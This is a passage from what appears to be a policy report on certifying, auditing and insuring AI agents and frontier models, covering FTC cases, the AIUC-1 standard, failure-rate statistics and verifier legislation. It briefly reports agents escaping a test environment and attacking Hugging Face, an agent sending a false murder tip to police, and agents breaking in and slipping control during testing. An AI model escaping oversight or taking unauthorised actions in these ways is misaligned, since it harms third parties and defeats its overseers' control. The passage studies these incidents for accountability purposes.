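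The FTC finalized its order in August 2025. The order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence", and requires the company to keep that evidence. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado must also post a description of the evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. This requirement would greatly help buyers of guardrails if every vendor followed it. What counts as reliable evidence for an AI product is less clear. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects that the evidence will probably have to include information about how the company trained and tested the model.

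### Legal cases about agents

The closest completed FTC case about agents concerns Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" to small businesses. The company said its product could work autonomously and replace customer-service staff, according to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm. The FTC sued in August 2025 and settled in March 2026. CFO Dive reports a judgment of $18 million, but the operators couldn't pay, so the FTC suspended most of it and they handed over $50,000. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) reports that the charges mainly concerned promises about earnings and refunds. The case confirms that the FTC will pursue a company that sells an agent with false promises, but it didn't test any safety claim.

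These rules give business buyers some protection. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service. DLA Piper (2026) sees the case as further evidence that the agency will act when the customers are companies.

Mondaq observed that the FTC appeared to have largely stopped bringing cases about what AI products could do, and had taken the unusual step of cancelling an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC then opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. Ferguson, the agency's chair, has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes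 that companies using agents will need logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. OpenAI allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

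No court has ruled on these allegations. The gap between 27 and 80 might have an innocent explanation, such as a broader definition of "incident" in the answers to investigators. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Still, an attorney general had to use a subpoena to get the count, which customers could not have found on a website.

The case also shows that buyers learn little from a phrase like "robust monitoring". A vendor could instead report what share of staged incidents its monitoring caught and how many hours detection took. Detection time may be more revealing than the share caught, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its own logs.

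### What a vendor has to disclose

Another tester can check a claim about a guardrail only if the vendor discloses enough to repeat the measurement.

| What to disclose | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| How many attacks and how many harmless actions the test included | A score of 99 out of 100 is much weaker evidence than 9,900 out of 10,000 |
| What kinds of attacks and harmless actions, with a result for each kind | Evolv's average hid the missed knives, and Workado's figure came from academic text |
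| The false-alarm rate at the same setting as the detection rate | A guardrail can catch nearly everything if it stops nearly everything |
| The version, settings and date | An update may have changed the result |
| Whether the training data included any of the test attacks | Familiar attacks are easier to catch |
| Whether the testers could change their attacks after seeing what failed | Real attackers can |
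| Who designed the test, who paid for it and who could edit the report | Evolv did all three for a test that it called independent |
| How many other tests the vendor ran | The vendor may have published only the best result |

A checkable claim might read (the product and numbers are invented): "In September 2026, version 4.2 at its default settings stopped 9,870 of 10,000 planted commands and 31 of 10,000 harmless customer-service actions. An outside laboratory wrote the commands after we had finished training, and its full report is available to customers." This is less catchy than "99% accurate", but another laboratory could check it by testing the same version. Publishing the commands could help attackers, so the vendor might share them only with other testers.

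Buyers can check the false-alarm rate themselves, because they have plenty of records of normal work. If a vendor claims a rate of 0.3%, a company could run 10,000 of its past actions through the guardrail and expect about 30 alarms. If it got 300, the vendor's figure wouldn't apply to that company, even if the measurement was honest. The detection rate is harder to check because most companies have no collection of realistic attacks and few people who could write one, so they would have to hire a tester or share the cost with other buyers.

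## AIUC-1, a certificate for agents tied to insurance

AIUC-1 is a certificate for vendors that want someone else to test their agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in July 2025 together with insurance for certified agents. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, likened the certificate to SOC 2. Unlike a SOC 2 auditor, who doesn't have to run the agent, AIUC attacks it thousands of times.

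AIUC also says the insurance gives it a reason to certify honestly, because it will lose money if the agents it certifies cause losses. Neither the rating agencies nor TRUSTe had such a stake. If AIUC is right, the insurance partly offsets the conflict of interest created when sellers pay for their own certification.

### What the standard requires

The July 2026 version of AIUC's standard contains 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC included that version in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system.

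| Domain | Requirements | Examples | Requirements for outside tests of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit which data the agent can reach; keep customers' data separate | 0 |
| Security | 10 | Detect planted commands; prevent unauthorised actions | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful and off-topic outputs; test before release | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict unsafe use of tools | 2 |
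| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs; name who approves changes; plan for failures | 0 |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use in cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction | 0 |

The six requirements for outside tests matter most for agent safety. One requires testers to check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, opens restricted information or makes decisions outside its job. They must repeat the tests at least every three months. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires anything similar.

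The requirements depend on what the agent can do. For example, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists the test for invented answers as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. Other requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users stop the agent.

Some measures within a requirement are also optional. To restrict unsafe use of tools, a vendor should limit the agent to approved functions, cap its transactions and log what it does, but it doesn't have to have a person approve sensitive actions. An agent could therefore earn the certificate even if nobody approves the web forms it submits. The Philadelphia police got their false tip through a form submitted that way. Limiting that agent to approved functions might not have prevented the tip either, because filling in forms was part of its job.

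None of the 51 requirements limits how often an agent may fail a test. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist explained that much of the standard is about disclosure because a hospital and a shop will tolerate different risks. That reason is sensible, but it means a buyer needs to see the failure rates and can't rely on the certificate.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Frequent revisions suit a fast-changing technology, but two vendors with the same certificate may have met different versions of the standard.

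### How ElevenLabs got its certificate

The vendor and its assessors first decide which agents the certificate will cover. A company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by an employee of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved. AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and help the vendor close any gaps. Next, AIUC tests the agent with simulated attacks, and finally the audit firm reviews the evidence. Most companies need four to eight weeks.

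Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional approval from AIUC, says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, not only policies. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, was the first company to get insurance based on an AIUC-1 certificate. Its product ElevenAgents runs more than three million voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. AIUC ran 5,835 tests on the product in 14 risk categories, and ElevenLabs says they confirmed the agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment". The announcement doesn't give the number of tests the agents failed or the version AIUC tested.

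It describes agents that customers build on the ElevenLabs platform as "up to 75% of the way towards certification", so these agents still need their own certificates. One customer took four weeks to get a certificate for its voice agent, which handles property enquiries. A buyer offered an agent "built on ElevenLabs" should therefore ask whether the certificate covers that agent or only the platform.

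Vendors can have their certificates added to a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* contains a general description of AIUC-1 and of Alpharun's product, sales-coaching software for insurers, banks and health companies. The useful details are in the full report, which large buyers request from the vendor. Kvist says the report lists the safeguards in place and gives the test results.

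Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that agents sometimes fail up to 25% of certain attacks in the first round of tests, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the vendor fixes the problems. This improvement is probably the best argument for AIUC-1. TRUSTe also said it made its members improve, but never said by how much. Still, an agent that went from 25% to 2.5% would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 28 independent attempts.

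Part of the fall may also come from vendors learning to pass the test. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, an investor in AIUC, raised this problem and cited research in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they attacked. Kvist answered that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter, and that when to stop testing is a judgement call that depends on what customers will pay for.

### What 5,000 clean tests would prove

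Suppose an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that happening would be (1 − p)^5000. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) = 0.0006, or 0.06%.

So the buyer could be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 0.06% of the time. That is a good result, but it still allows up to 600 failures in a million actions.

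The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for any single type of failure, because fewer tests cover it. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests average 417 per risk category. Passing all 417 would show only that the failure rate in that category is probably below 0.72%, or 7,200 in a million. A buyer who mainly fears unauthorised refunds should ask how many of the tests were attempts to obtain one.

The tests also have to be independent, and they probably aren't. Mindgard points out that AIUC's 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack, such as one planted command in several languages. In the worst case, the 5,000 tests might be 50 attacks in 100 versions each, with the agent handling every version of an attack the same way. The buyer would then learn about as much as from 50 tests, and the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8%.

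The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. AIUC bases its scenarios on documented incidents, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. Most callers aren't attacking the agent, so it may fail much less often in ordinary use than in the tests. But it can also fail in ways nobody has documented. Before July 2026, a tester working from past incidents would have had little reason to check whether an agent sends made-up murder tips to the police.

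ElevenLabs' platform had more than three million voice agents, so there was about one test for every 500 of them. Customers gave their agents different instructions and tools, so one could infer little about a particular agent even from a perfect score for the platform. AIUC accepted this point in general terms when it told the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a bank has set the agent up properly, and that no certification should "imply a guarantee of safety".

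Kvist said AIUC was experimenting with testing and certifying agents in single deployments, such as a bank's customer-service agent running under that bank's policies. This is promising because the certificate would cover the agent in the buyer's own setting, unlike a certificate for the vendor's management.

### One company in most of the roles

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC, with advice from vendors, buyers and researchers |
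| Approve the audit firms | AIUC |
| Choose the audit firm and pay for the certificate | The vendor |
| Help the vendor close gaps | AIUC |
| Test the agent | AIUC |
| Review policies, code and logs | The audit firm |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Arrange the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay the claims | An outside insurer |

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser sees three problems with this arrangement. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor has a lot of freedom over what the certificate covers. The vendor also picks the auditor, as it does for SOC 2. But Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC earns money at nearly every stage. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies and cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that these earnings create conflicts of interest at every step.

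AIUC's staff advise a vendor on closing gaps in its safeguards and then judge whether those safeguards work. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers of AI management systems from doing this, but it doesn't cover AIUC-1. The advice helps small vendors, but AIUC understandably wants its own recommendations to succeed.

Who approves the auditors matters too. BSI, a British certification company, is accredited by three national bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work, but for AIUC-1 its approval comes from AIUC. AIUC would be the only organisation with a duty to notice if BSI carried out an AIUC-1 audit carelessly, and it wants more audits to take place.

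Vendors also help to write the standard. Mindgard lists ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice. This is common in industry standards, and the vendors know things about agents that nobody else does. It is less troubling than Evolv helping to draft the criteria for its own weapons scanner, because anyone can read AIUC-1 and object to it.

Mindgard could find no published procedure for what AIUC does when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. AIUC may be strict about this in practice, but TRUSTe also promised regular reviews and, according to the FTC, skipped many of them. So Zeltser's advice to ask vendors for their latest quarterly test results is good, and a vendor that has just passed should be happy to share them.

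The AICPA could bring in some outside oversight. In October 2026, it and AIUC introduced a joint offering, which is still in a pilot and expected to launch fully in early 2027. The offering's value to buyers will depend on whether someone other than AIUC approves and inspects the auditors. Even then, accountants' peer reviewers don't repeat the audits they review. The offering would also do little about conflicts of interest in the testing if AIUC remained the only tester.

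### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

Labenz asked the founders about the comparison with credit ratings. Kvist replied that Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". His co-founder Rajiv Dattani explained that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on those policies, so after large losses AIUC would earn much less from them, or nothing.

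So an outside insurer carries the loss, and AIUC risks only its pay. At AIUC's launch, Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC's policies covered up to $50 million in losses and were backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", without naming them. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* likewise mentions only "leading insurers". Mindgard says that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer and names Beazley, a British insurer, as one of its partners, but gives no source for this.

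AIUC's direct financial stake in an agent's safety may be small. Suppose a vendor pays AIUC $100,000 a year for certification, which is within the range that Kvist called broadly correct, and $200,000 for insurance. The other numbers in this example are invented. AIUC keeps 15% of the premium, or $30,000, plus 10% of the insurer's profit on all its policies. If the agent is weak and adds $500,000 a year to expected claims, AIUC's share of the profit falls by $50,000, but it earns $130,000 by certifying the agent and selling the policy. The loss of profit share alone would deter AIUC from certifying the agent only if the extra claims came to more than $1.3 million a year.

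The insurer in this example would lose at least $330,000, so it has a much stronger reason to object. The founders' better argument is that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. A similar threat to its reputation was supposed to discipline Moody's, but an insurer is more likely than most buyers to notice an undeserved certificate, because it sees every claim and can compare it with the test results.

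That protection covers only harm that leads to a claim. The false tip cost Philadelphia's police almost nothing and would have cost an insurer nothing, although most people would want a safety certificate to guard against such tips. Vendors buy the insurance separately, and a certified vendor without it has no policy to claim on.

The evidence is also somewhat circular. Insurers have little history of losses from agents, so AIUC offers them its test results as a substitute. Kvist, quoted by ElevenLabs, presents the insurers' willingness to provide cover as a sign of their confidence in the certificate, but that willingness rests mostly on AIUC's own tests. This will change once insurers have paid enough claims to check whether agents that did well in the tests cause fewer losses.

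An agent can be insured without being safe, because insurers also cover high risks, such as houses on hurricane coasts, and charge more for them. A buyer would learn more from the price of a policy than from its existence, since a vendor that pays $10,000 for $1 million of cover has presumably convinced its insurer that a large claim is unlikely. The buyer can ask for the price, the insurer's name, the limit and the exclusions, and whether the policy covers the buyer's losses or only the vendor's.

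Buyers may soon be able to compare insurers' opinions. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, describes a Canadian firm that, like AIUC, assesses AI systems and arranges insurance for them as a managing general agent. In November 2026 another insurer, Cowbell, announced a policy for American businesses that use AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). A company that plans to use an AI agent for refunds could ask for insurance quotes for two different ones. If one costs much more to insure, the company has learned an insurer's opinion of them that neither vendor paid for.

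### Light bulbs and crash tests

AIUC's founders often cite two cases in which insurers funded tests that people came to trust. The first is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in Chicago in 1894, when electric wiring was new and was setting buildings on fire. Fire insurers financed it because they paid for the damage. Manufacturers later took over the cost by paying to have their products tested. This made UL a seller-pays certifier, and it has been largely successful.

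UL had some advantages that AIUC lacks. An insurer can often find out what started a fire, and a lamp that passes the test is almost the same as the next thousand from the factory. UL's inspectors also visit factories unannounced to check that the products still match the tested sample. AIUC's quarterly tests serve a similar purpose, but a vendor can change the agent that all its customers use the day after a test. The standard relies on the vendor's own tests to catch problems with such changes.

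The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a better model for independence. American car insurers founded it in 1959 and still fund it. It buys most of the cars it crash-tests from dealers, and it publishes bad ratings along with good ones. A sister organisation collects claims data from insurers that cover most of the country's private cars.

| | UL | Highway safety institute | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|
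| Who pays for the tests | Insurers at first, then manufacturers | Insurers | Vendors |
| Who decides what to test | Manufacturers apply | The institute, mostly | Vendors apply |
| Who learns of a failure | Mainly the manufacturer | Everyone | Mainly the vendor |
| What loss data existed | Insurers' records of fires | Claims and deaths for millions of cars | Very little |

Kvist told Goldman that "it's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". That is mostly right, but Toyota also doesn't choose whether the institute tests its cars and can't keep a bad rating private. ElevenLabs chose to apply to AIUC, and if its agents had done badly, the public would probably never have heard about it.

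The institute also checked its ratings against real crashes and found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Careful drivers may be more likely to choose safer cars, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

Even so, carmakers learned to design for the test. In 2012 the institute began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned a "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that rating again. The institute found the problem because it was free to run a test no carmaker had asked for. A vendor that fixes its agent's failures in the scenarios in AIUC's library may similarly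 leave the agent weak against attacks the library doesn't include.

### Do certified agents cause fewer incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incidents in certified and uncertified agents. The certificate is new, and companies have little reason to report small failures. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that many write off losses of a few thousand dollars, so insurers never learn of these losses.

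Suppose 10% of companies using uncertified agents have a serious incident in a year, and certification halves that rate to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need to follow about 435 companies using certified agents and 435 using uncertified ones. It would also have to account for the fact that vendors that apply for a certificate may have been safer or riskier to begin with, a problem Edelman encountered with TRUSTe.

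AIUC and its insurers could run a simpler study without uncertified agents. They know how often each agent failed its tests and will learn which agents led to claims. If agents that failed 5% of the tests later cause several times as many claims as those that failed 0.5%, the tests measure something that matters to buyers. If there is no relationship, vendors are paying for tests that don't predict losses. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage banks to record incidents and near misses in a common format, which would make such studies easier for everyone. AIUC could start by publishing the failure rates of the agents it has already certified.

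## Licensed verifiers and audits required by law

AIUC approves the firms that audit agents against its own standard, so no outside body has a duty to catch careless audits. Some American legislators want government to license private firms to check AI developers, and to revoke the licence of any firm that does poor work. Bills usually call such a firm an independent verification organisation (IVO). Most of the proposals would still let developers choose and pay their verifier.

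### Regulatory markets and California's failed bill

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which government would license and hold to safety standards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which opposes the current bills, summarises the argument for them, which is that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies building them, and that rules written in advance go out of date. On this argument, private verifiers are closer to the technology and have competitors, so they might write better standards and keep them current.

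The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version called "private governance", in which developers would join because certification protected them from some lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit, turned it into a model state law and backed a California bill, SB 813. Under that bill, the state attorney general would have accredited private organisations to set safety standards. Developers that met the standards could have gained protection from tort claims (lawsuits over harm). SB 813 failed in 2026, but AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

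A legal shield gives developers a strong reason to join, but it also means they are buying protection from lawsuits. They would want the certificate even if no customer believed it, as with the credit ratings that regulators required. If the verifier had been lax, people injured by the product would lose their claims.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has gone further than any other state. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Developers don't have to take part. The act doesn't assign verifiers or set a fee, so a developer would presumably choose a verifier and pay it.

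A firm that wants approval has to name the harms it will check for, define an acceptable level of each risk, and propose measurements and targets. This could improve on AIUC-1, which sets no maximum failure rate. But a verifier that wants customers has a reason to propose easy targets, and the department would need enough expertise to notice. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes an earlier version of the act, in which an agreement between the state and each verifier would have set minimum standards for the verifier's audits. The final act requires each verifier to set its own standards.

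Verification gives the developer a modest benefit in court. If somebody sues over an injury or property damage, the developer may present its verification as evidence, but only for a harm that the state approved the verifier to check. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required.

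The department's commissioner may suspend or revoke a verifier's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, if it breaks the pilot's rules, or if it isn't independent. A verifier can also lose approval when a model it verified causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, but only if the harm reveals a serious flaw in its methods. That condition is sensible because a model can cause harm even after a good verifier has checked it.

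The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Suppose 20 developers were verified on the first day and each had a 2% chance a year of causing a serious injury. There would be a 60% chance of no serious injuries by the deadline. If the verifiers were useless and the true risk was 4% a year, there would still be a 36% chance of none. The evaluation could show whether developers wanted to join, but probably not whether verification made anyone safer.

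### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require outside checks across the United States. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates the introduction to 23 July and lists the bill as pending in committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

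The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two kinds of check. The lighter one applies to "large" developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the past three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to verify that it followed the framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

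This audit has the same weakness as a SOC 2 report, because a company can pass by following a poor framework. The bill therefore adds a second check for "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They must hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework and other precautions are good enough. The check covers models they use only internally as well as those they release.

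The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Sending them simultaneously makes it harder for a developer to soften the findings, as Evolv's staff did with the report on its weapons scanner. But the bill doesn't forbid the IVO from sharing drafts with the developer first. The IVO must also describe any limits on what it could see.

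Licensed IVOs could still reach very different conclusions, because the bill defines an acceptable level of protection as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it gives no numerical threshold. An IVO that is optimistic about AI and one that is pessimistic could disagree in good faith about the same evidence, so a developer could choose an optimistic one. The Commerce Department would write more detailed rules, which might reduce these differences.

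The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence from the AI industry. The same would apply if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This rewards verifiers for reporting problems, but also for listing every conceivable one, and a report with 200 recommendations may be hard to act on.

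The bill's verification rules protect the IVO in court but give the developer no defence. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the licensed IVO that assessed it, except over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms might accept the work, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the protection also means that a careless verifier mainly risks losing its licence and reputation.

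| Proposal | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What the developer gains in court | How the verifier loses its licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | The developer | The developer | The idea doesn't depend on any benefit | Government withdraws it for failing safety standards |
| Fathom's model law and SB 813 | The developer | The developer | Protection from some tort claims | The state withdraws its approval |
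| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, if it takes part | Presumably the developer | Evidence it can use in some private lawsuits | The commissioner may revoke approval, for example over flawed methods |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer | Presumably the developer | No defence under the verification rules | The Commerce Department must revoke it on listed grounds |

### An Illinois law and a White House accord

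Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law of this kind. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

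In an accord the White House released on 29 September 2026, some large AI companies also committed to monitoring risks, setting up internal controls and having outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings. But as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

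Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so tighter rules would probably bring her company business. Her criticism is still fair, because under the accord as she describes it, a developer could hire the firm that had designed its controls, limit the review to the parts that worked well, and publish a favourable report.

### Developers would still hire their own referees

A licence doesn't remove the conflict of interest. AI Frontiers objects that developers in these schemes would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives a verifier a financial reason to relax its standards. Supporters expect competition to help. Fathom (2026), for example, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". But Bolton and colleagues found that a second rating agency can make rating inflation worse, because issuers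 can choose the more generous agency.

Frontier verifiers would also have very few customers. Suppose eight developers were large enough to need an IVO and four IVOs shared the work equally. Each IVO would have two customers, and losing one would halve its income. Before 2008, rating agencies similarly depended on a few powerful customers.

Revoking a licence is a weak threat if regulators do it only after a disaster. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million from a developer and would lose $100 million in future business if it lost its licence. If a badly protected model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, approving it would cost the IVO an expected $1 million but keep the developer's $20 million. The chance of losing the licence would have to exceed 20% before approval lost the IVO money on average. Because catastrophes are so rare, only someone who repeats the verifier's work can make that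 chance large enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which amounts to a back-check. But it wouldn't have to order any, while the colleges in Gujarat repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. The bill also lets developers keep choosing their verifier, whereas Gujarat's reform assigned auditors at random. Congress could add random assignment from a list of licensed IVOs without changing much else.

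Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool could work much as it did in Gujarat, with every large developer paying in and a separate body hiring the evaluators.

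Developers also complain about the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. But even a $20 million verification fee would be small for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years. Sharing secrets with outsiders is probably the more serious burden.

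### Making developers buy insurance

AI Frontiers argues for requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer inspects a risk before setting a price. The developer would still pick and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would eventually lose its own money. AIUC's scheme for certified agents uses a weaker version of this incentive, since an outside insurer pays the claims.

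Insurers don't seem eager to cover AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 insurers asked in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. State regulators approved over 80% of these requests. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to cover them.

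The insurers have good reasons to be cautious. By the industry's usual test, generative AI fails three of the nine conditions for an insurable risk. Nobody knows how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers at once, while insurance normally relies on most customers having no claim in a given year. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

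Coverage is also small compared with the harms frontier laws address. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25–50 million per customer, and even OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in property damage. An insurer with a $50 million limit would bear 5% of a loss that size. If the chance of such a loss were 0.1% a year, the insurer's expected annual cost would be $50,000, out of a total expected loss of $1 million, so it would have little reason to pay for a thorough inspection.

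Compulsory insurance may therefore suit ordinary agents better than frontier models. Wrong refunds and leaked customer records happen often enough for insurers to learn from, and the losses are usually small enough for a policy to cover. CSIS sees insurance as a complement to licensed verifiers. It recommends licensing IVOs so that insurers can find out what they are covering, and it also recommends a national database of AI incidents and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. The database would also help verifiers, who need to know whether the companies they approved had fewer incidents.

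### Evaluators that don't charge developers

An outside evaluator can also work without a fee from the developer. METR is a non-profit that runs on donations and has said it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to models. It therefore has no paying customer to lose if it writes a harsh report.

METR's requests can be useful before it publishes anything. For example, Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR. But METR can read only the internal records a developer agrees to share.

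A developer may have good reasons to keep some of the evidence behind a report secret, but a company with something to hide would give the same reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act's reasonable solution, developers could redact trade secrets and security details from the public report, but officials could read the full version and decide whether a redaction went too far.

Being funded by donations doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. He argues that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at the company under review, and that the rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will lead the company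 to deny it access next time.

These gaps don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. But an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to the records. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs that right.

### How hard the assessor looked

Independent audits can differ greatly in depth. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, proposes four assurance levels to make the difference visible. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. AVERI treats the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

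Such a scale would help buyers, who currently see the word "audited" on both reports that took a week and reports that took a year. However, a level describes how much evidence the auditor had, not what the auditor found. A company could fail a thorough audit and pass a shallow one, so buyers need both the level and the result.

Assessors also need freedom to investigate and report. In *Assessing AI* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, calls for impartial investigators with no limits on what they may examine or how they describe their findings. Vendors set the scope of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments, so both limit what assessors may examine. The group's later article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), adds that a badly designed scheme could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect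 AI companies more than the public.

A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether it applies to them, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking it. A frontier AI law that applies above set revenue and computing thresholds should be harder to avoid.

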